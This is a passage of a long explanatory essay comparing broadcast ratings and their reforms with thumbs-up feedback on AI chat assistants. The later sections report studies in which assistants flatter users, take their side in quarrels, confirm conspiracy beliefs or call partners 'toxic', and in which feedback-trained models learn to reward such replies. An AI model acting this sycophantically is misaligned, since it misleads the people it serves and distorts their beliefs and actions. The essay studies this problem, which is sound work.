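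A simplified version for television shows what can go wrong. Let one programme be worth 6 points more to a viewer than anything else they could do that evening, and let every further programme be worth 1 point less than going to bed. After each programme, impulse wins with probability *p* and the viewer stays for another. The average number of extra programmes is then

*p* / (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.5, the viewer watches one extra programme on average and gains 5 points from the evening. If the broadcaster ends every programme on a cliffhanger and *p* rises to 0.8, the viewer watches four extra programmes and gains only 2 points. At 0.9, the viewer watches nine extra programmes and loses 3 points, so anyone who foresaw this would leave the television off.

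Average viewing therefore rises from two programmes to five while the viewer's benefit falls by more than half. If the broadcaster pushes further, viewing can suddenly drop to nothing, and until then a perfectly accurate rating would look like steady success.

More viewing can also leave the viewer better off. The same rise from two programmes to five would do so if the later programmes improved until each was worth 1 point more than going to bed. Kleinberg and his colleagues likewise find that some ways of increasing engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so a company that sees only the increase cannot tell which effect it has had.

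### The case for letting viewers decide

Mark Fowler, who chaired the FCC from 1981 to 1987, argued in a 1982 article with Daniel Brenner that the commission should treat broadcasters as businesses and let viewers' choices define the public interest. The FCC dropped its guidelines on news and public affairs while he was chairman.

People who share this view argue that adults know better than officials what they want to watch. A critic who calls popular programmes trash is asking for the critic's taste to prevail, often at other people's expense. A broadcaster loses money by misjudging the audience and so has good reason to correct the mistake, but a regulator loses nothing. And a government that can decide which programmes are good may favour those that serve its own interests.

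In *Regulating Broadcast Programming*, Krattenmaker and Powe (1994) wrote that the regulation of broadcast content "has failed miserably". They wanted private station owners to control what they broadcast, as newspaper owners control what they print. Crandall's *Regulation of Television Broadcasting* notes that before cable spread, Americans could receive only three to five channels on sets with seventy-five or more unused places on the dial. Crandall suspected that technical limits did not fully explain this. On this account, viewers needed more channels rather than more supervision of the few they had.

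The growth of cable supports Fowler's side of the argument. Once there were more channels and viewers could pay for them, many neglected audiences got programmes without an official having to decide which audiences deserved them. Fowler's supporters can also argue that what people watch is a more reliable guide to what they want than what they say. Klein noticed that people complained about television, or claimed never to watch it, and then watched it every night. A broadcaster who believed them might have made serious programmes for an audience that did not exist.

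But not every critic of ratings is a paternalist. Steiner, Spence and Owen take viewers' tastes as they are and ask how well television satisfies them. The 3,000 people who want drama or documentaries already have those tastes, and no channel will show what they want.

Viewers also have less power over commercial television than shoppers have over a market. Shoppers pay for the butter they buy, but advertisers pay for the programmes, and they care more about some viewers than others. Anderson and Gabszewicz therefore describe viewers' sovereignty as "filtered and muted". With a perfect count, advertisers would know exactly how many viewers of each kind a programme had, but they still would not value a retired farmer as highly as a young professional.

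Kleinberg and his colleagues appeal to what viewers themselves want when they stop to think, so they don't substitute a critic's judgment for the viewer's either. But what viewers want is hard to find out, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable when they talk about their viewing. Asking them about a programme they have just watched, as appreciation scores do, is probably more reliable than asking what they like in general, though some will still give the respectable answer.

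The argument for "merit goods" does override the viewer's judgment. Merit goods are things a government encourages because it considers them good for people or society, even if people would not choose enough of them on their own. Political news is a common example. A viewer who learns how the government is performing may vote more wisely, which also benefits others, so even someone who chooses perfectly well for themselves may watch less news than would be best for everyone. Many countries have used this argument to justify public funding for broadcasting.

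Wildman and Owen concede that the argument has some merit but leave it out of their analysis, because nobody can measure such benefits objectively and any standard would reflect somebody's personal values. Fowler's supporters can fairly ask whose values, but leaving the choice to ratings also involves a value judgment, because it gives no weight to how one person's viewing benefits others.

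## Which corrections worked in broadcasting?

Critics of the ratings disagreed about what was wrong with them. Some thought the count was inaccurate, some thought broadcasters were cheating, and others, like Minow, thought that even an honest count rewarded the wrong programmes. It is fairest to judge each correction by the fault its supporters wanted to fix, because audits can't make networks value small audiences and public subsidies can't repair faulty meters.

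### Congress and the auditors

In July 1950 Stanley Breyer, who managed a San Francisco radio station, bought a full page in a trade magazine to propose testing whether Hooper or a rival firm, Pulse, was measuring audiences accurately. A committee of broadcasters designed a test that would have cost about $140,000, and the Advertising Research Foundation later designed another, but nobody carried out either. Beville explains that broadcasters then took their complaints to Congress.

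A Senate subcommittee questioned the ratings firms for one day in June 1958 and mostly heard each firm defend its method. Oren Harris, who chaired a House committee, was more thorough. In 1960 he asked the American Statistical Association to review the firms' methods, and his investigators interviewed ratings firms, networks, stations and advertising agencies. Public hearings followed, with 30 days of testimony between March 1963 and September 1964.

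In *Rating the Audience*, Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith (2011) interview Gale Metzger, who worked for Nielsen in those years. He recalls that the statisticians judged the methods reasonable, but that the hearings exposed some firms that were in effect making up their numbers. Some of these firms closed almost immediately. A review of methods can easily miss fabrication, because a firm that invents its figures can still describe a good way of collecting them.

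Nielsen had real data but had not told its clients about all the compromises behind it. Two of Harris's investigators searched the company's bins and found parts of a confidential memo by its chief statistician. He had listed weaknesses in the system to justify a bigger budget. One of the investigators, Rex Sparger, later tried to rig Nielsen's panel. The memo embarrassed the networks, which had been using Nielsen's ratings to sell advertising.

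Harris decided against a law. His committee's final report, in 1966, recommended that the industry regulate itself under congressional oversight. Broadcasters had already set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now called the Media Rating Council, which began work in 1964. Ratings firms apply voluntarily for its accreditation, which requires them to disclose their methods, meet minimum standards, and pay for audits by outside accountants.

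The auditors check how the firm draws and recruits its sample, and how the people in it compare with the population. They also check whether meters, diaries and interviewers record accurately, and how the firm edits the data and calculates the ratings. The firm must disclose its response rates, its adjustments and any errors in its published reports. Balnaves and colleagues describe the Council's role as ensuring that ratings services "say what they do and do what they say". A firm can therefore meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that half the homes it approached refused, although the refusals may still distort its ratings.

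Beville credits the audits with more accurate interviewing, better records, tighter security and clearer estimates of sampling error. By the mid-1980s auditors were spending about 6,000 hours a year on them. Beville had served on the Council, so he had reason to favor it, and he gives no before-and-after measurements. But auditors could see most of these improvements directly, and a firm that expects an inspection has good reason to keep its records in order.

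Metzger doubts that criticism alone ever changed Nielsen much, and he agrees with Beville that it took competition from AGB to make Nielsen adopt the people meter. After leaving Nielsen, he co-founded a research firm that tested Nielsen's methods for the networks. One of its studies found that the longer a people meter had been in a home, the less often people pressed the buttons, so viewing seemed to fall when it may not have. Metzger thinks nobody has dealt with this problem properly since.

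In the 1990s Metzger's firm used the networks' money to build a complete rival service, called SMART. SMART ran a trial in Philadelphia but closed in 1999, when the networks would not provide their half of the $100 million needed to expand it nationally. Balnaves and colleagues report that Nielsen later adopted many of Metzger's innovations, which supports his point about competition.

Accreditation is also voluntary. In July 2004 the Council's audit committee voted to withhold it from Nielsen's new people meters in New York, citing problems with minority audiences and faulty equipment, but Nielsen was still free to use them. The following year four senators proposed making accreditation compulsory for television ratings, but their bill did not become law. The campaign against the meters was partly self-interested. News Corporation, which owned television stations, had hired three public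 relations firms to organise a "community organization" called Don't Count Us Out.

The pandemic was a bigger test. Nielsen stopped sending staff into homes in March 2020, so broken meters went unrepaired and the panel shrank. The networks were astonished that reported viewing fell while people were stuck at home. In May 2021 the Council concluded that Nielsen had understated viewing among adults under 50 by roughly 2 to 6 percent that February. The Council suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings in September 2021 and restored it in April 2023.

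For those nineteen months, networks and advertisers kept using Nielsen's figures for most of their deals because both sides accepted no other measure. The suspension still had some effect. Nielsen repaired and rebuilt its panel, and several networks began to sell some advertising on rival firms' figures. It is hard to say how much of the repair was due to the Council and how much to customers threatening to leave.

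### Joint ownership

In Britain, the broadcasters and advertisers took control of the ratings. After the commercial channel ITV started in 1955, two ratings firms and the BBC's own researchers argued in public about how many people were watching what. According to Landy and Scholes's *Getting the Most Out of Audience Appreciation Data*, the BBC and the ITV companies agreed in principle on a joint system in 1978 and set up the Broadcasters' Audience Research Board (BARB) in 1980. BARB took over television measurement in 1981. Its owners later included Channel 4, Channel 5, the satellite broadcaster BSkyB and the advertising agencies' trade body.

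BARB decides what it wants measured and invites research companies to bid for a contract to do the counting for several years. For one five-year contract it approached about 140 companies, of which about 40 asked for the detailed specification and four were serious contenders. Beville thought this arrangement could be cheaper than the American one, because the winner would not have to spend money finding customers. But he expected that a board of rivals would make decisions slowly and that a company with a secure contract would have less reason to improve.

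Joint ownership settled the argument about whose figures to use. It also makes the method harder to bias, since broadcasters gain from high ratings but advertisers have to pay for them. It is less certain that British ratings became more accurate than American ones, because nobody has a true count to compare them with.

British radio gives some support to Beville's worry about slowness. The BBC and commercial stations set up a joint body, RAJAR, in 1992. Benson (2014) reports in *An Investigation into BBC Radio 4 Comedy Appreciation Ratings (AIs)* that more than twenty years later RAJAR was still using diaries and publishing results once a quarter, about six weeks after the quarter ended. Weekly results would have been very expensive and needed the agreement of the whole industry.

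Nor does joint ownership rule out fraud in the field, since the Indian bribery allegations arose under BARC, which is also jointly owned.

Australia had a simpler safeguard for many years. Two firms, McNair and Anderson, ran separate radio surveys, and clients bought both, so everyone could see when the results disagreed. This safeguard depended on both firms being able to stay in business, and it ended when they merged in 1973.

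### Making the ratings harder to game

Beville predicted that the incentive for sweeps stunts would dwindle if firms measured audiences in all 52 weeks of the year. A simple example supports his prediction. Suppose a four-week stunt raises a station's rating by 3 points, and the station uses the measured average to sell advertising for a quarter of the year. That average rises by the full 3 points if the firm measures only those four weeks, but by about 0.9 points (3 × 4/13) if it measures all 13 weeks of the quarter.

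American ratings firms put meters in more cities from the 1980s on, and Nielsen stopped using paper television diaries in 2018. A consultant told TVNewsCheck that sweeps stories had become far less gimmicky, as Beville had expected. The consultant's account is plausible, though stations were also losing viewers and money over those years and could afford fewer stunts. Ratings mattered no less with year-round meters, because managers could now use them to judge every night's programmes.

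Secrecy is the main defence against bribery. Beville writes that after the hearings, ratings firms tightened security so much that the opportunities for tampering had almost disappeared. Sparger's 1966 attempt shows that this was too optimistic, at least at first, though Nielsen caught it in time. A firm can also replace panel homes regularly, so a stolen list soon goes out of date. These measures don't help much if the people who visit the homes are selling the names.

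A ratings firm can also look for signs of bribery in the data. If a home that usually watches 20 minutes of news a day leaves one news channel on for nine hours, the firm can remove it from that day's figures as an outlier. But homes that nobody has bribed may do the same during an election or after an earthquake, so a rule strict enough to catch the bribed homes would also remove real viewers on the days when news channels matter most. The firm could have staff decide case by case, but then somebody might bribe the staff.

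When BARC resumed its ratings for news channels in March 2022, it published them as four-week averages. Averaging reduces the effect of short bursts of cheating. In the Mumbai example, five bribed homes raised a small channel's rating from 0.5 to 0.78. If those homes watched the channel for only one week in four, its average would rise to 0.57. But the Mumbai police alleged that homes were paid monthly, and a bribe that lasts all month raises the average as much as it raises each week's rating.

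Averaging also reduces chance error, though by less than it would if BARC drew a new sample of homes each week. But it makes an honest channel wait a month to see the full benefit of a better programme.

In November 2025 the Indian government proposed further changes. The panel would grow to 120,000 homes, and ratings would no longer count viewing from landing pages, which would remove the reward for buying landing pages. But publication of the ratings stopped again in 2026, so India has not yet had ratings under stable rules for long enough to show whether its reforms reduced cheating.

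### Asking people what they thought

None of these measures helps a programme that a few people love. *The Television Audience* (Goodhardt, 1975) explains that audience size is a poor guide to a programme's appeal because it also depends on the time of day, what is on the other channels and what the rest of the family wants to watch. The BBC had been working on an alternative since the 1930s.

Robert Silvey became the BBC's first head of listener research in 1936. The BBC had no advertising to sell, and its managers told him that his findings were not to decide policy. He accepted this, saying that "map-making and navigating were quite different functions". His findings were still useful. For example, some senior staff believed that nobody dined before eight, but one of his first surveys showed that most people had finished their evening meal before seven.

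In 1941 he began collecting appreciation scores. About 10,000 people volunteered, and he formed panels of 500 for different kinds of programme. Each week they received questionnaires about selected broadcasts and gave each one they had heard a mark out of ten. The average, multiplied by ten, was the programme's appreciation index. Benson reports that most programmes scored between 65 and 85, which made it hard to tell them apart.

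After the war Silvey therefore replaced the marks with five grades. A+ meant "I wouldn't have missed this programme for anything" and was worth 100 points, while C− meant a complete waste of time and was worth nothing. The grades between them were worth 75, 50 and 25. If 100 listeners gave 10 A+, 40 A, 35 B, 10 C and 5 C−, the index would be

(10 × 100 + 40 × 75 + 35 × 50 + 10 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 60.

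The BBC changed the scale several more times, so scores from different decades are not comparable. Until 1984 it recruited the radio panel through on-air appeals, which brought in too many middle-class listeners. By 2014 a research company was running an online panel of about 20,000 people for the BBC. On a typical day, around 6,000 of them rated the BBC's television and radio programmes from one to ten.

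An average can hide a divided audience. If half the audience gives a comedy 10 and the other half gives it 4, it scores 70, the same as a comedy that everybody gives 7. Benson examined more than 650,000 responses to BBC radio programmes and concluded that the average summarised them poorly. Listeners also had their own marking habits, so a programme's score depended partly on who was listening.

Windle and Landy observe in *Measuring audience reaction in the UK* that there would be no point in measuring both appreciation and audience size if the two simply rose and fell together. In *Audience appreciation and audience size*, Barwise, Ehrenberg and Goodhardt (1979) found that information programmes had smaller audiences than entertainment programmes but higher appreciation scores, but that among programmes of the same type, those with larger audiences tended to score slightly higher.

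Both patterns can hold at once. For example, two documentaries might draw 2 million and 3 million viewers and score 74 and 76, while two comedies draw 8 million and 10 million and score 66 and 68. Within each genre, the more popular programme scores higher, but across all four programmes the correlation between audience size and score is strongly negative (about −0.9).

Barwise and his colleagues suggest that a demanding programme has to be more enjoyable than an undemanding one before people will watch it. The scores can therefore mislead. A documentary may score higher than a comedy because the people it would have bored were watching something else and didn't rate it.

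Research gives little support to reformers' hope that appreciation scores would reveal programmes with small but devoted audiences. *The Liking and Viewing of Regular TV Series* (Barwise and Ehrenberg, 1987) found that viewers of series with small audiences liked them somewhat less than viewers of popular series liked theirs. *Patterns of audience appreciation ratings for television programmes* (Carrie, 1997) searched a large set of British data for programmes with very specific and highly appreciative audiences and found none, even among extreme cases.

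Such audiences could still exist without showing up in the scores, because a mark out of ten has a ceiling. A viewer who would pay $20 for an opera and one who would pay $3 may both give it a 9. The scores are a much better measure of whether people liked what they saw than of how much they would miss it.

The BBC sometimes acted on its appreciation figures. The comedian Frankie Howerd got poor figures for his first months on the radio show *Variety Bandbox* in 1946, and the BBC told him to improve or leave. He realised that he was relying on facial expressions that listeners could not see, so he worked on his voice and tightened his scripts, and the figures soon rose. This is Howerd's own account, but it describes how a good measure should help someone find a fault and fix it.

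The soap opera *EastEnders* had a disappointing audience in the summer after its launch in 1985, but its appreciation scores were climbing. Peter Menneer, who ran the BBC's audience research, later wrote that without the scores, the disappointing audience might have shaken the makers' confidence. He had an interest in saying so, and the BBC might have been patient anyway, but the programme became one of the BBC's biggest successes.

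Radio 4's comedy commissioner relied on the scores more than television executives did, because she had no ratings for individual programmes. After *My Teenage Diary* scored 72 late at night, it moved to an early-evening slot with more listeners, where it scored 77. But she renewed a series that had averaged 57 and dropped one that had averaged 80. One producer told Benson that he would use a score if it helped him and ignore it otherwise.

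The scores also became a form of publicity. When critics attacked the BBC's coverage of the Queen's Diamond Jubilee in 2012, the corporation's director-general replied that viewers had in effect given it eight out of ten.

The Netherlands has measured appreciation and audience size in the same survey since 1987. This makes the two easier to compare, but people who have just given a programme a low mark may avoid it the following week to seem consistent, which would change the viewing that the survey is meant to record. How far Dutch schedulers acted on the marks is less clear than in Britain.

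American networks have had a measure of how much viewers like programmes since 1958, when a service called TVQ began posting questionnaires to a national panel. People rated each programme they knew on a scale from "one of my favorites" to "poor". By the 1980s about 1,200 people were returning the forms, a response rate of about a third. The networks used the results to find well-liked new programmes that few people had discovered and old favourites that people were watching out of habit. They were trying to predict future ratings, so TVQ probably saved some programmes but did not change what the networks wanted from them.

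Other American attempts failed to find customers. From 1979, a Seattle company gave 200 homes a box called Vox Box, with buttons including "excellent", "informative", "funny", "boring" and "dumb". The company later abandoned it for lack of buyers. In 1981 the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public stations, helped pay for a trial in which more than 2,800 people rated programmes as entertaining, informative, useful or different. The trial did not lead to a regular national service.

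Beville explains why commercial broadcasters were not interested in measuring how much audiences liked programmes. Popular programmes usually did well on measures of quality, researchers trusted what people watched more than what they said, and networks already tested new shows themselves. Advertising agencies were used to buying airtime by the audience's age and sex, and they distrusted untested measures of liking.

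### Paying for different programmes

Other reformers tried to change what broadcasters gained from a large audience. The BBC is funded mainly by a licence fee that households pay whichever programmes they watch, so it can make a programme for a small audience without losing income. The European comparison of news found that public channels chose sensational topics somewhat less often than commercial ones, as one would expect if this freedom matters.

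Public broadcasters still need an audience, because people who never watch may object to paying. By the late 1950s, ITV had roughly 70% of the viewing in homes that could receive both channels, and the BBC responded with more popular programmes. Public broadcasters can also lose their income for political reasons. In 2025 the US Congress withdrew federal money from public broadcasting, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed.

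The Dutch instead gave airtime to associations, many of them Catholic, Protestant or socialist, partly according to how many members each had, so that every part of society could speak for itself. Then TROS, which had grown out of a pirate station, attracted members quickly with light entertainment. Its rivals copied it so widely that the Dutch coined a word for the trend, *vertrossing*. Competing for members pushed programmes in much the same direction as competing for audience size.

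Subscription does more for people with strong tastes, as the economists' models predict. A subscription channel needs each customer to find at least one thing worth the monthly fee. A drama that 10 subscribers in 100 would cancel without may be worth more to the channel than a quiz that 60 of them watch but would not miss. The American channel HBO kept *The Wire* going for five seasons, from 2002 to 2008, although the show's audience was small.

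But subscription excludes people who can't pay, and it doesn't keep violence off the screen, as HBO showed plenty of it. Streaming services that began without adverts have also started selling them, as Netflix did in 2022, which gives them a new reason to care how many people watch each programme.

Governments have also ordered broadcasters to show certain programmes. In 1990 Congress told the FCC to consider, when it renewed a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs. Congress set no minimum number of hours and largely let stations decide what was educational. Some listed the cartoon *The Jetsons*, on the grounds that it taught children about life in the 21st century.

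In 1996 the FCC tightened the rule. To be sure of routine licence renewal, a station now had to broadcast three hours a week of programmes made specifically to educate children, at times when children were awake. Almost all stations soon reported that they did. But in 2008 researchers working with the advocacy group Children Now rated only 13 percent of the episodes they examined as highly educational and 23 percent as minimally so.

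The Spanish-language network Univision counted a soap opera about twin girls who swap identities towards its quota of educational children's programmes, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $24 million to settle the matter. Most stations were more careful, but they had little reason to do more than the rule required. A half-hour programme that taught children a great deal counted the same as one that barely qualified, and choosing the cheaper one left more money for the rest of the schedule.

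In 2003 the British Parliament relaxed commercial broadcasters' duty to make children's programmes, leaving them much freer to decide how many to make. Over the next ten years, ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 cut their spending on new British children's programmes by more than 90%. A ban on junk-food adverts around these programmes also contributed by reducing the income from them, but the size of the cut suggests that the old duty had been keeping many programmes on the air.

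### Did programmes change only when money or duties changed?

The table sets each correction beside the fault it addressed.

| Correction | Fault | Evidence of effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearings, 1963–64 | Invented figures and undisclosed methods | Some firms closed, and the industry set up audits | Worked |
| Audits and accreditation | Careless fieldwork and poor disclosure | Better records and security, but Nielsen remained the main currency while suspended | Worked in part |
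| Joint ownership | Rival figures and one-sided methods | One agreed set of British television ratings since 1981, but bribery allegations in India | Settled disputes, did not stop fraud |
| Year-round metering | Stunts during surveys | Trade accounts of fewer gimmicks | Probably worked, but made the pressure daily |
| Secrecy of panel homes | Bribery | Nielsen caught Sparger's scheme, but field staff still know the addresses | Necessary but not enough |
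| Outlier rules and four-week averages | Sudden false rises | Smaller effect from brief cheating, none on lasting bribes | Unproven |
| Appreciation scores | Ratings ignore enjoyment | Some changes to BBC programmes and schedules | Worked where editors chose to use them |
| Public funding | Neglect of small audiences and serious subjects | Slightly less sensational news on public channels | Worked in part |
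| Subscription | Neglect of strong minority tastes | More specialised channels and long runs for some little-watched dramas | Worked for those who could pay |
| Children's television quota | Too few educational programmes | Nearly universal compliance, few highly educational episodes | Raised quantity more than quality |

It is roughly right that audits improved the ratings, if "improved" means that the firms became more honest and careful. The threat of a competitor seems to have mattered more than any audit for larger changes in method, such as the people meter. One reading of the record is that the programmes themselves changed only when money or legal duties did.

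Better information can change programmes by itself. Howerd changed his act because of an appreciation score, and *My Teenage Diary* moved to a better slot after receiving one, although neither the BBC's income nor its legal duties had changed.

The correction worked most clearly at a broadcaster that lost no advertising when it backed a programme with a small audience. American networks had similar information from TVQ, but used it to look for future hits. How a broadcaster earns its money seems to affect how it uses a new measure, even when its income stays the same.

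Changing how broadcasters were funded or what they were required to air did not guarantee better programmes either. Dutch associations competed for members with light entertainment, and American stations filled their required three hours with whatever would meet the rule. In 1971 the FCC took part of the evening away from the networks, hoping for more local and original programmes, but stations filled much of the time with game shows.

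## What does a thumbs-up measure, and whose is it?

Broadcast ratings firms tried to choose a sample that resembled the public, whereas the makers of chat assistants mostly rely on the very few users who decide to press a button.

### Who presses the button

Published response rates range from about one message in a thousand to one in fourteen. The lowest is for Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, where users can press and hold on a message to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages get one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 0.6 percent of about 36,000 turns, and to at least one turn in 2 percent of conversations.

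The highest rate comes from BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports that early users of the larger version marked 4 percent of replies up and about 3 percent down. A later paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), reports lower rates but covers only people who agreed to share their conversations. Of those users, 31 percent gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, and they marked 2.6 percent of replies up and 2.2 percent down. BlenderBot's users had come to try out a research project, whereas a developer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and rate the help.

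A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers and 60 percent of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1 percent of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2 percent of the time. The company receives 30 thumbs-up (3,000 × 0.01) and 40 thumbs-down (2,000 × 0.02), so only 43 percent of its feedback is positive, although most answers satisfied the user. With five million answers, it would receive 70,000 thumbs, and 43 percent of them would still be positive.

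In general, if *s* is the proportion of answers that satisfy, *u* is how often satisfied users press up and *d* is how often dissatisfied users press down, the positive share of the feedback is

*su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

The company could tolerate this error if it stayed the same from one version of the assistant to the next. If a better version satisfies users 70 percent of the time, the company gets 35 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and the positive share rises to 54 percent, correctly indicating an improvement. But suppose the new version still satisfies users only 60 percent of the time and ends its answers more warmly, so that satisfied users press thumbs-up 1.5 percent of the time. The company then gets 45 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, or 53 percent positive, which is almost the same rise as if the answers had improved. Radio stations benefited from a similar effect when they reminded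 listeners to send back their diaries.

A company can't correct for this without knowing *u* and *d*. It could try to estimate them by asking a random sample of users about answers they hadn't rated, though some of those people would refuse too.

Users give more feedback in their next messages than through thumbs. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of the developers' follow-up messages. About 7 percent of all turns were negative and 1 percent were positive, so this method found feedback more than 13 times as often as thumbs did. It is biased toward negative feedback, because people have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, while a satisfied user can just carry on working. The model's labels matched those of human judges only 75 percent of the time.

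The same data show why conversation length is a poor sign of satisfaction. Conversations with negative messages averaged about 10 turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. Long conversations give people more chances to complain, which may explain some of the gap, but many of the developers probably kept going because the assistant hadn't solved their problem.

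### Whose approval counts

Little is known about the people who give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* (2024). More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. The researchers wanted people who had given feedback, but they recruited partly through forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the ages and sexes may reflect who uses those forums as much as who gives feedback.

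Even in a representative group of users, people who send more messages would have more influence. A ratings firm counts each panel member once in a programme's audience, but a company that counts thumbs lets each user rate every answer. If one person sends 200 messages a week and another sends ten, and both rate 1 percent of the answers, the first person's tastes will count 20 times as much. A company could limit how much feedback it takes from each person, as Meta limited how many conversations it took from any one character.

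People also disagree about which answer is better. When Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the same pairs of answers from Meta's character chats, a preference model predicted about 71 percent of the choices on which all three agreed, but only about 60 percent of the choices made by a single random annotator. The gap reflects both carelessness and taste. A model that learns one score for everybody will lean toward the majority's taste, even though an assistant could give each person the kind of answer they prefer.

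Cooper and Zafiroglu also object to the form of the feedback. Each user rates, alone, how well one answer performed. Users can't use the buttons to discuss an answer with one another, or to say whether an assistant should be doing a task at all. People who don't use the assistant have no say, even if its answers affect them. In the earlier example of the angry letter, the landlord could not rate the advice the assistant gave the tenant.

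Still, simple feedback can be very useful for correcting simple faults. OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, along with other data, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor.

### When people press it

The timing of a rating affects what a model can learn from it. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up in Meta's character chats and found four biases.

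People often didn't rate an early clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these ratings will therefore favour a long answer over a clarifying question, even when the question made the good answer possible.

People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. They may have been rating the whole conversation, but the model learns to associate the thumbs-up with the farewell. Han and colleagues saw the same habit among Meta AI users, who often added a heart as they left.

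The share of thumbs-up also depended on the task. If, for example, 90 percent of the thumbs in romantic role-play were positive but only 50 percent of those for generated pictures were, a model could predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the task, without learning anything about what makes a good picture.

Finally, the model's predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the reply itself. If a user was already delighted, the model predicted a thumbs-up for almost any reply.

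Some of these biases do more harm than others. When a developer compares several possible replies to the same message, the task and the user's earlier mood are the same for all of them, so neither should favour one reply over another. They only make the predictions less informative than they seem. But picking the highest-scoring reply directly rewards long answers and affectionate goodbyes. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of each bias, and people may use thumbs differently with an assistant they consult for work. After its twelfth version failed, Meta took the biases seriously enough to use predicted thumbs only to choose examples, not as a direct reward in training.

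Treating a lack of feedback as disapproval also causes problems. When Han and colleagues trained their model to predict hearts, they treated every message without one as a negative example, so a helpful answer that someone used without sending a heart counted the same as a useless one. The model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when an assistant turns them down.

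Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users who gave hearts to a share of their first day's messages 10 percentage points higher than other new users had 8 percent higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. If half of the group that gave fewer hearts stayed, about 52 percent of the other group would. That is a small difference in staying for a very large difference in hearts, since the average is one heart per thousand messages. The study controlled for first-day use, but people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

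### What approval rewards

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. This held for each of the three risks in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. In such conversations, the assistant might confirm that strangers were plotting against the user, call the user's partner "toxic", or write a personal message for the user to send word for word.

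The researchers also looked at the smaller number of conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on the assistant's judgment or sent its words gave ratings well below average, probably because many of them expressed regret. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition."

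A thumbs rating can register harm only if the user has noticed the harm by the time they rate the conversation. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give a thumbs-down, but one who ruins a friendship by sending a message may well give one if they return to the same conversation to say what happened.

The high ratings may have other explanations. People in emotional conversations may press thumbs-up more readily than people fixing a spreadsheet, even if they are no more satisfied, although the researchers found the same pattern across subjects. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

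The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. This could mean that Claude or its users had changed, or that different people were giving feedback. As assistants make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people press thumbs-down to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the ratings alone, much as the National Football League could not tell how much of its audience growth came from new viewers and how much from Nielsen's new way of counting them.

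Experiments can show more directly whether people prefer flattery, because the researcher decides who gets it. In March 2026, *Science* published an expanded version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model whose replies either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

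People who got the endorsing model rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 9 percent. They also trusted it more and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. They became 25 percent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair".

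The preference is modest, and the design may exaggerate it. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral answer, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of being told off. All participants were in the United States. The researchers did not check whether the quarrels turned out worse. Some participants may also have been in the right. But for the experiments with invented quarrels, the researchers chose cases in which a large online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants still preferred the answer that took that person's side.

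A preference model does not have to share this weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into these kinds of harm and generated 32 answers to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring answers. These were harmful about as often as randomly selected ones, so the model did not reward the harm, as raw thumbs seem to, but it did not reliably discourage it either.

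### The evidence that users reward ability

None of this means that users mainly reward flattery. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed votes from Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. He estimated how much each feature of an answer contributed to its chance of winning, and then how much better off users were with the models available in July 2025 than with those of a year earlier.

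He estimates that the benefit to the average user grew by 38 to 54 percent, depending on whether people pick the best model for each question or stick to one company. He attributes 61 percent of the gain to improvements in what he calls intelligence, measured by test scores, reasoning ability and how much text a model can take in at once, and the rest to tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding, but only a little over half in practical guidance.

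This is good evidence that voters notice when a model gets better at its job, but weaker evidence that they benefited, because Caoui infers the benefit from their votes. If a voter prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, his method counts the wrong answer as more valuable. That matters because he also found that voters like a positive tone and strongly dislike tentative answers, which an honest assistant sometimes has to give.

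Caoui's result is compatible with the experiments on flattery, because a programmer can run the code before voting, while someone who asks about a quarrel knows only their own side of it. Approval should follow benefit most closely where people can check an answer before they rate it, since otherwise they have to go by how it sounds. Even for small talk, user ratings are only a fair guide. The paper *BlenderBot 3* reports that paid reviewers agreed with 70 percent of users' thumbs-up and 79 percent of their thumbs-down.

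### Arena and the comparison with Nielsen

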